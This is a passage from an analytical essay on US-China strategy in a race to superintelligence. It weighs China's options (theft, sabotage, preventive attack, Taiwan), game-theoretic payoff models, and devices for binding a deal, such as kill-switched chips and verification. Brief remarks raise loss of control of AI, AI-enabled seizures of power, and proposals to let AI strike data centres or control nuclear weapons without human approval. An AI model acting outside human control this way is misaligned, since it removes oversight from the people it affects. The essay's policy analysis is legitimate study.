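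An essay in China-US Focus argues that cooperation of this kind depends on a shared understanding of the risks and does not require much trust. This would explain why the two governments agreed on an incident channel within weeks of a serious incident, even while quarrelling over distillation. It also fits Jiang's pre-summit view that more concrete steps "might also need some accident or crisis". If he is right, the next bad accident could do more to bring China into an agreement than extending the American lead by several months.

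## What China could do instead of accepting terms

The agreements China made in 2026 left it free to keep building AI. If a coalition asked it to limit its most advanced AI, China could refuse and try to catch up, withhold supplies the coalition needs, sabotage the coalition's project, or use force. These alternatives affect whether two of the six premises hold: that the coalition can keep a large lead, and that no attack comes before the deal. They also determine how much China has to lose by refusing.

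### Catching up

China's least dangerous response is to keep competing. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner points out that manufacturing accounts for less than a fifth of what Nvidia charges for a chip, and that chips account for 50 to 60% of the cost of a data centre. So even if each chip cost China three times as much to make, a data centre would cost at most about a quarter more. He adds that China built roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. But in late 2026 China's main difficulty was making enough chips, since forecasters expected Huawei's output to be only a few per cent of Nvidia's.

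A wider gap makes theft more attractive, because stealing the best model would save China more months of work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, report that leading AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level scale of security. They doubt that any quick fix could get a company even to level four within a few months, and only level five would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced government. China would still need enough chips to run a stolen model and improve on it, so its shortage of compute would limit what it gained. A coalition far ahead might also use its better AI to protect its networks.

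Katzke and Futerman think the coalition's lead is at risk whether or not it stops Chinese spying. If the spying works, China keeps pace and the lead disappears. If the coalition stops it, China loses one of its more peaceful ways of catching up and has more reason to attack. Very tight security would also tend to concentrate the project at a few sites, so a single attack could do more damage.

China might also be content to follow, letting American companies pay for the breakthroughs and then copying them quickly. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, raises this possibility in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). The past two years fit this pattern fairly well, but following makes sense only if China's leaders think the country can survive a period in second place.

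### Rare earths

China refines around 90% of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for powerful magnets and some chipmaking equipment. In October 2025 it announced that it would require export licences even for some foreign goods containing small amounts of them. Officials would review applications case by case if the use involved advanced chips or military AI. Within weeks, Trump and Xi agreed to a truce. China suspended the new rules for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. The truce also covered tariffs and farm goods, so rare earths may not fully explain the US concession, but China got some relief from export controls without having better AI.

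A wider gap in models doesn't by itself weaken this kind of pressure, and China would have more reason to use it if it were falling behind. Its success depends on how much China's customers have stockpiled and how soon they can open refineries elsewhere, which usually takes years. It would work better against a coalition that still had most of its data centres to build than against one a few months from superintelligence.

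### The argument of *The Manhattan Trap*

Supply restrictions may be too slow if China thinks it is about to lose. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence would then give it a reason to attack. Their argument has five steps:

1. Superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a rival with nuclear weapons.
2. Governments put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence could do.
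3. A government that expects to lose the race will therefore see the winner's project as a threat to its existence.
4. It has to act before the project is finished, because by the first step nothing could deter the winner afterwards.
5. It might hope to keep an attack on data centres or chip factories limited, since both sides would want to avoid a nuclear war.

They conclude that the losing government might rationally prefer the danger of attacking to the danger of waiting. They take the first two steps from people who want to race, without trying to prove them, and argue that anyone who accepts those steps as reasons to race should also expect the race to be very dangerous.

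The fifth step seems the weakest. Katzke and Futerman concede that full nuclear retaliation would be as bad for China as letting the United States finish. A limited attack would have to do enough damage to remove the lead. An attack that set the coalition back six months would put China ahead if it had been two months behind, but would leave it still behind, and possibly at war, if it had been 24 months behind. A wider gap therefore gives China a stronger motive to attack but makes one attack less likely to close the gap. The most dangerous gap may be a medium one, large enough for China to expect defeat but small enough for one attack to change the result.

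That reasoning is less comforting if superintelligence is very close. A desperate government might value even a six-month delay, or plan to attack more than once. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes an attack as especially likely if the rival's AI systems were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. It compares this to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba.

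Aschenbrenner also expects strong incentives to strike first. He thinks a rival would want to disable the leader's computing clusters before the leader could use them to develop missile defences or drone swarms. The deal he proposes is partly meant to prevent such a strike, but he would offer it just when China had the most reason to launch one.

### A prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma

People who think a race is unavoidable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think it is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to race only if it expects the other to.

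The table shows both games, with the coalition's payoff first and China's second. The prisoner's dilemma payoffs come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who use them to illustrate the view they reject. The trust dilemma payoffs come from Katzke and Futerman. Payoffs cannot be compared across columns.

| What the two sides do | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3, 3 | 10, 10 |
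| Only the coalition races | 4, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only China races | 0, 4 | 0, 2 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a side whose rival holds back gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back, so it races. In the trust dilemma, it gets 2 by racing and 10 by holding back, so it holds back too. Katzke and Futerman value winning alone at only 2 because the winner might still face a war, lose control of its AI, or see a few people use the AI to take over the government.

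The payoffs also determine how much trust each side needs. If *p* is the chance that the other side holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better when *p* is greater than one-ninth, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could be far from perfect and still be enough. But the result depends heavily on the value of winning alone. If it were worth 9 instead of 2, each side would need to be more than 50% confident that the other would hold back.

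A large lead could turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma for the coalition. If its leaders thought a 24-month lead would let them build superintelligence safely, they might value winning alone at more than the 10 they would get from mutual restraint, and race whatever China did. China would then do better to race too, since it would get 1 instead of the 0 it would get by holding back. Advocates of a lead could reply that they never relied on mutual restraint, and that without a lead the coalition would have to trust China.

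The right game-theoretic model depends on how dangerous governments think superintelligence is. Katzke and Futerman give the example of a United States that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If it considers losing control and China building superintelligence equally bad, it will race. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* also allows for either a race or cooperation, with cooperation possible if the two governments decide that the risks of speed outweigh the benefits of being first.

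### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposes using the threat of attack to prevent a race for dominance. The proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to attack because the other could destroy it in return.

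Under MAIM, if one country makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project. They might first interfere covertly with model training and, if that failed, go as far as physically damaging data centres. Each government knows this, so none makes the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is already roughly the situation, because AI projects are easy to sabotage. They propose making it more stable by agreeing in advance how responses would escalate, building data centres away from cities, and giving rivals a way to check what a project is doing.

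If states would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let it gain a decisive lead, the coalition's plan to get far ahead and then offer China a deal would fail early. China would not wait to hear the terms, and the coalition would either stop short of a decisive lead or have its project sabotaged. Countries could still compete, but only within limits their rivals would tolerate.

Mazarr, also at RAND, doubts that the threat is credible in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and no obvious threshold would show when to act. A country might also reach superintelligence before it was attacked, and then be able to prevent the attack. Mazarr thinks both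 governments would end up watching each other with near-paranoia, ready to strike on ambiguous evidence. He also notes that mutual assured destruction kept the peace because each side could retaliate after being attacked, whereas MAIM depends on a constant threat to attack first.

Other critics have similar doubts. In *Refining MAIM*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argues that nobody could reliably monitor the limits a country must not cross, and questions whether sabotage would stop progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) finds that a rival's progress is harder to observe than the proposal assumes. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* by restating their main premise that countries have a strong incentive to threaten sabotage, because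 a rival with sole control of superintelligence might be able to overcome nuclear deterrence.

The critics make a good case that MAIM would be an unreliable way to keep the peace, but a frightened government might still try to sabotage the coalition, even if the attempt was likely to fail. China might also have some success with weaker AI, since GLM 5.3 could break into recent versions of Firefox when it was only months behind the best models. A 24-month gap would probably make this much harder if the coalition had used the time to strengthen its defences.

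### Taiwan

China could also hurt the coalition's project without attacking American territory. It claims Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the advanced AI chips. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner compares this to most of the world's uranium deposits being in Berlin in 1960.

A blockade or invasion of Taiwan would probably stop most new supplies of AI chips. At the recent pace of growth, a nine-month halt in deliveries would leave the coalition with roughly half the compute it had expected. But the coalition would keep the chips it already had, and China would lose access to new ones too. A war could therefore delay a project that still needed several years of new chips but do little to stop one that was months from success.

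If China's leaders expected AI to make American forces much stronger, they might decide to act against Taiwan early, because their chances of taking the island would get worse each year. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. But China's claim to Taiwan long predates the AI race, and its leaders would have many other reasons to risk a war or avoid one.

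### Why China might not attack

Chinese leaders may not recognise the danger in time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that officials with no experience of superintelligence will tend to dismiss it as science fiction. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports on official Chinese views, experts there do not expect a moment of profound disadvantage. They expect a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Katzke and Futerman reply that the coalition could hardly hide the electricity, supply chains and researchers that a superintelligence project would need. But China could know about the project and still misjudge how close it was to success.

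Chinese leaders could also understand the project but doubt that it would give the coalition a decisive lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) lists several possible doubts. A decisive lead might be impossible, the United States might not be on course to get one, or it might not use one to threaten China's survival. China might also expect to catch up later. Each of these doubts reduces the pressure to start a war, even if China is not certain about it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a country might need to be many steps ahead in AI to overpower a rival.

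Nuclear weapons give China another reason to be cautious about attacking American data centres. An attack could escalate into a nuclear war, and Fearon argues in Kreps and colleagues that China wouldn't need to take that risk to survive. To disarm China, the coalition would have to destroy submarines, mobile missiles and hidden weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. China could make it harder by adding decoys and disconnecting its weapons from outside networks. Fearon thinks even superintelligence would struggle to guarantee success.

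*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a model to show what would change if he were wrong. In an ordinary nuclear standoff, let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the other side's weapons, *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* the cost of attacking. A strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

[*I* + (1 − π)*D*] / π.

With *I* at 1, *D* at 100 and an even chance of success, the prize would have to be worth more than 102. A country that waits normally survives, so it has little reason to gamble. In the model, the leader of an AI race ends up dominating the loser completely, so waiting no longer protects the side that is behind. But that domination would begin only after the leader had succeeded. China would have to decide whether to attack before then, while both countries could still retaliate.

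Researchers disagree widely about how likely an attack is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high extreme, and the RAND researcher Zachary Burdette and his co-authors at the low one. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash developed a framework for judging when AI might lead to preventive war. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, finds that the probability is low, and that a country is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on human-level AI than to stop a rival from getting one. This suggests that the coalition itself might use force when China was about to catch up.

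If nuclear deterrence survives superintelligence, the coalition is safer while it builds its lead but has less to bargain with afterwards. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy. The United States has thousands more nuclear warheads but has not been able to make North Korea give up its weapons. China has a much larger arsenal and economy, so it might be able to refuse the coalition's terms even if it fell far behind in AI.

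## Whether the coalition's offer can be believed, and when to make it

Even if China had no good alternative, it would have to decide whether to trust the coalition's offer. Aschenbrenner's coalition would promise non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, but it would have to keep both promises after it had won, when China could do little if the coalition broke them.

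### What the promises would mean in practice

The two sides would probably read "non-interference" differently. Beijing counts Taiwan among its internal affairs, so it could demand an end to American arms sales to the island. It also objects to foreign attempts to get around its censorship, whereas an American company would see a chatbot that answers questions about the 1989 Tiananmen killings as an ordinary product. The coalition could more easily keep a narrow promise, such as not to invade China or disable its nuclear forces, but that would leave out much of what the Communist Party fears.

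Some benefits are easier to take back than others. If China used the coalition's models over the internet, the coalition could cut it off within hours. The coalition could also stop selling new chips, although China would keep the old ones. The coalition could not take back a drug formula or a published training method. Training methods would do more than medicines to reassure a government that fears falling behind, but sharing them would erase much of the coalition's lead.

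### Wanting to keep a promise and being unable to break it

A victorious coalition might well want to keep its word. Superintelligence could make it so rich that sharing would cost it little, and other countries would watch how it treated China before signing anything. In his January 2026 essay, as The Decoder summarises it, Amodei asks democracies to use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

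These reasons all depend on who is in charge at the time. China can't know who will govern the United States in ten years, so it would want a promise that the coalition's future leaders couldn't break.

American law gives China some reason to believe the coalition's offer. The defence think tank NIPP (2026) argues that Beijing expects the United States to obey any AI rules it signs, because the rule of law backs American treaties, while the Communist Party would make sure China did not. NIPP argues from this against an agreement. But if Beijing does expect the United States to comply, the coalition's promises are worth more to China than they might seem.

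A government can leave a treaty without breaking the law. President Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) cites that agreement as a warning because it lasted barely two years. A formal treaty would be harder to get, because the Senate has to consent. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that private companies own the laboratories and data centres, and that Congress, the courts and the states could each obstruct a president trying to carry out a deal.

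The allies would have to keep the promises too. If the coalition promised China advanced chips, China would need something controlled by each of the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. If each had a 90% chance of keeping its part of the deal for ten years, and they decided independently, there would be a 59% chance that all five did. But allies that had signed the deal might restrain an American president who wanted to break it.

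The coalition's own supporters would also make a promise of non-interference harder to believe. Corr wants the G7 and NATO to adopt Amodei's 2024 strategy within months, including its hope that AI will help democratise China. Chinese analysts already look for a hidden purpose in American concessions. When Washington began approving some chip sales, Fudan CGAIG described the change as a compromise between keeping the Chinese market and stopping China from catching up, not as a softening of policy.

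An elected government also might not control the winning AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, worries about a power struggle between the president and the head of an AI company over who commands the superintelligence. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he says the winner might be able to become dictator of the United States. That person might feel no obligation to keep an earlier government's promises to China.

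### Devices that could bind the leader

Some of the most detailed ideas for binding both governments come from Plan A, a scenario in *AI 2040*, which Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published in July 2026. *AI 2040* recommends this scenario rather than predicting it. The American and Chinese governments agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

#### Publishing the offer in advance

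The coalition could publish its terms years before it expected China to accept them. This would leave it less room to bargain, because China could treat the published terms as a minimum and ask for more. But voters, allies and Chinese officials could hold later governments to those terms.

A coalition that meant to cheat would publish the same offer as an honest one, and any new government could withdraw the offer. Friedman recommends domestic legislation that can survive a change of leaders, along with withdrawal periods and outside arbitration. A year's notice of withdrawal would help China only if it could still do something useful in that year.

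#### Delivering benefits early

China would not have to rely on the coalition's promises for benefits it had already received. Under Plan A, companies would publish how they train their most advanced models, though not the weights. Kokotajlo calls this "a serious concession to China", since the United States would give up its lead in algorithms. The United States would keep its lead in compute, and the deal would lock in part of that lead.

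If the deal collapsed, China would keep what it had learned. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that China would have caught up in algorithms and probably in chip technology, and might use its industrial strength to win the race that followed. Secret projects would benefit too. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, estimates that they could use 38% of all progress in AI capabilities if companies published their research, compared with 7% under the strictest secrecy. The coalition could limit its losses by releasing the benefits in small instalments, but China would have to trust the coalition to send the next one.

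#### Putting compute within the other side's reach

Plan A would also let the United States and China destroy each other's new data centres. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction. Each country's new chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from the other country. As a cruder backup, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, on China's border, and China would build its own in Canada.

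If the deal broke down and either side moved to seize the other's data centres, the owners would destroy their chips before leaving. Both countries would then use the chips they had kept in "cold storage", and the ratio between their holdings would be roughly the same as before the deal.

Of these devices, only this one would give China a way to hurt a coalition that broke its word. It also has the largest downside, because much of the economy would come to depend on those data centres. Mongolia and Canada might refuse to host them, though Kokotajlo thinks other countries would volunteer.

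Forethought doubts that the threat would work. Detecting a breach might take days, by which time the cheating side could have copied its AI elsewhere or sent troops to defend its data centres. A Chinese leader who suspected a breach would also have to wreck both economies to carry out the threat, and China would end up further behind. In the scenario, China in 2040 has a little over half as much compute as the United States, but only a tenth as much in cold storage.

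*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises the opposite worry, that China might use the switch for an unrelated purpose if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's did. It also criticises Plan A for having no procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point. When the scenario's two governments disagree in 2031 about a risky training method, their presidents bargain and threaten each other over the phone. Kokotajlo replied that even this would be better than the present situation, and that he would welcome a better procedure. Friedman fears that a false alarm could lead one side to strike first. China might therefore hesitate to use the switch over a suspected breach but still be tempted to use it during a war over Taiwan.

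#### Mutual verification

China could punish a breach only if it detected it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that governments could probably verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One method would need special hardware in the data centres and a separate facility, trusted by both sides, that could check their records without revealing secrets. Plan A estimates that about 99% of the compute that matters is in large data centres, and that monitoring equipment would add at most 1% to the cost of each new one. But Friedman points out that, by the project's own assessment, much of the essential work is behind schedule or has not begun.

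Smuggling could spoil a deal that both governments wanted. Kokotajlo points out that if Beijing doesn't know where its smuggled chips are, it can't prove that they aren't in a secret project. He would either enforce the export controls properly or repeal them. Verification could also leak sensitive information, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) concedes, although it argues for an early deal. The paper also concedes that the United States would give up its technological lead.

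#### Letting AI keep the promise

AI might eventually make promises binding. Forethought suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres if they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. In Plan A, once researchers are very sure that they have solved alignment, governments give AI the final say over nuclear weapons, so that no leader can launch them in a coup. A coalition could similarly build a superintelligence that would refuse to break the coalition's treaty with China. Beijing would need to verify that the AI would refuse and that nobody could retrain it later, which nobody yet knows how to do.

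Apart from this last possibility, every device depends on China still having some power over the coalition. A coalition with a decisive lead could protect its data centres or move its AI out of them, and could turn the inspectors away. So it would have to bind itself before its lead became decisive, which is earlier than Aschenbrenner would make the offer.

### Plan A and the case for an early offer

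Plan A calls for an agreement while several countries can still reach a similar level. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the plan's call for a "verified slowdown" involving companies in several countries.

Governments would ban rapid intelligence explosions, and the published research would let firms in other countries catch up. Each government would regulate its own companies, and other countries with large AI programmes or important chip suppliers would join within a year or two.

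Kokotajlo imagines a president making this choice in 2028 or 2029. He gives three reasons for the United States to accept even though it is ahead: it might lose control of its AI, a few people might use the AI to seize power, and frightened rivals might start a war. Astral Codex Ten adds that China has a reason to accept too, since a side losing the race should welcome an enforced tie.

China may not agree that it is losing. Kokotajlo suspects that Chinese leaders don't take loss of control very seriously and think time is on their side, and he doesn't expect them to sign an agreement while they believe both. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that they will change their minds within a few years, because China already leads in electricity, batteries, industrial robots and much else. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research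 Institute, is more hopeful. It quotes Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, who offered in 2025 to discuss "robust rules" for AI through the United Nations, though that is a much smaller commitment than letting American inspectors into Chinese data centres.

The United States might be even harder to persuade than China. Kokotajlo thinks it is probably less likely to want a deal, because a country in the lead finds it easier to believe that things are going well. Friedman argues that Washington would reject the concessions that would attract Beijing, and that Beijing would see a deal preserving a decisive American advantage as containment. Plan A would adjust the terms, perhaps by giving the United States a larger share of compute, but it puts the chance of something like its proposal happening at only 5 to 20%.

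The coalition could also make a smaller offer now. Friedman suggests that the two countries notify each other of certain activities, allow limited access to declared civilian data centres, test models for the same catastrophic abilities, and conditionally relax some export controls. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, wants each side to see enough of the other's safety work to ease its worst suspicions, and would keep chips and tariffs out of the talks. These steps would give China less, but China would not have to trust the coalition with its future.

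### The case against offering early

An early offer gives up leverage, and a coalition that waited might get better terms. NIPP argues that China is behind in models and hardware, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up.

Supporters of an early deal can reply that better terms are worth little if China doesn't believe them. They would also keep the lead in compute, which is much larger than the lead in models. A slower American pace might not help China much. Kokotajlo thinks China makes so much of its progress by copying American work that the best way to slow it is for the United States to slow down. He now leans towards regulating American companies first, perhaps by limiting research and training to 20% of their compute, then asking China to match the rules.

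The other objection, from Aschenbrenner, is that breakout would be too easy. Plan A responds that China could divert only about 0.5% of world compute to a secret project. If that were enough to reach superintelligence in two years, the big laboratories could probably get there in a few months, so the race without a deal would be even more dangerous than people think. If AI progress needs enormous amounts of compute, the secret project would be too slow to matter. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* still puts the chance of a secret project overtaking the deal, or threatening to, at around 20%.

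This answer works less well against a government that openly breaks the agreement and uses its main data centres, and the danger would grow each year. In Plan A, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Forethought calculates that an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Forethought would prefer to freeze the stock of chips at first and let algorithms improve slowly. That would leave less compute for a cheater to use, but algorithms are easier to steal than chips.

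Slowing down too early could also backfire. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that a badly run pause could use up political support and part of the lead while models are still too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. It puts the chance of a great future at 95% after ten years of Plan A done well, 50% after a crude slowdown of the same length, and 20% with no slowdown. These are one person's guesses, but they imply that running a slowdown well matters more than having one at all.

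### Waiting for a milestone

The coalition could announce now the terms it will offer once its AI reaches a set level, such as doing half of a leading company's research. Until then, it could keep its lead and develop inspection equipment. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* similarly favours extending the American lead to gain time and leverage, while speeding up work on verification and keeping diplomatic options open.

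A fixed milestone for opening talks would make it harder to keep putting them off, as Western governments did in the Cold War. Both sides would need to be able to see when it had been reached. China couldn't tell how much research AI was doing inside an American company unless the company let outsiders measure it and publish the result. Both sides would know when a calendar date arrived, but AI might reach the dangerous level first. The coalition might also redefine the milestone as it got closer. And a Chinese government that disliked the terms would know how long it had left to act.

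### A worked decision with an 18-month lead

Suppose the coalition is 18 months ahead, and in 12 months its AI will be able to automate machine learning engineering, which would begin the 18-month takeoff period in Gan's model. At full speed, the coalition would have superintelligence in month 30 and China in month 48. The coalition can offer terms today, announce now that it will offer them when it reaches the month 12 milestone, or wait until it has won.

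In Gan's figures, the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed, 40% if the coalition first pauses for 12 months, and 4% if everyone keeps to a careful common pace. If a deal has an even chance of lasting (roughly Plan A's estimate for ten years) and a failed deal leaves the full 75% risk, a deal gives a 60.5% chance of avoiding catastrophe (half of 96% plus half of 25%).

All the benefits of a safe superintelligence are worth 100, and a catastrophe is worth nothing to either side. The division of the benefits is invented. China gets 45% if it signs today, 35% if it signs at the milestone and 10% once it has lost. For simplicity, the same division applies if the deal fails.

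| When the coalition offers terms | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Worth to the coalition | Worth to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 60.5% | 33.3 | 27.2 |
| At the milestone | 60.5% | 39.3 | 21.2 |
| After winning, with a 12-month pause on the way | 60% | 54.0 | 6.0 |
| After winning, with no pause | 25% | 22.5 | 2.5 |

China does better the earlier the offer comes, while the coalition does best by waiting, provided it actually pauses. If the coalition puts its chance of pausing between about 34% and 53%, it should prefer to make the offer at the milestone. If the chance is below about 34%, it should prefer to make the offer today. Trump's refusal in September 2026 to slow down suggests that the chance may not be high.

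The table also leaves out war. If waiting added more than a 27% chance of a ruinous war, the milestone would be better for the coalition than waiting, even if it was certain to pause. China would have more reason to risk that war if it expected to get 6 rather than 21.

Offering terms today carries a different risk, because the inspection equipment isn't ready. Suppose it takes a year to install, China cheats at full speed throughout, and the coalition stops completely. The 18-month lead would shrink to six months, and the coalition could still recover. With the gap of three to seven months between public models in late 2026, the same cheating would put China ahead. A lead makes an early offer safer for the coalition. If China refused, the coalition would lose little and could repeat the offer at the milestone.

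The equipment might be ready by the milestone, but by then China would have had a year to prepare a response and the coalition a year to find reasons to delay.

If the coalition could bind itself to give China 35% even after winning, it could wait, pause for a year, and still leave China with 21, almost exactly what the milestone deal offers. The coalition would then get 39 instead of 54. But once it had won, it could take the 15 it had promised to give up at any time, and China would know that when deciding whether to wait quietly.
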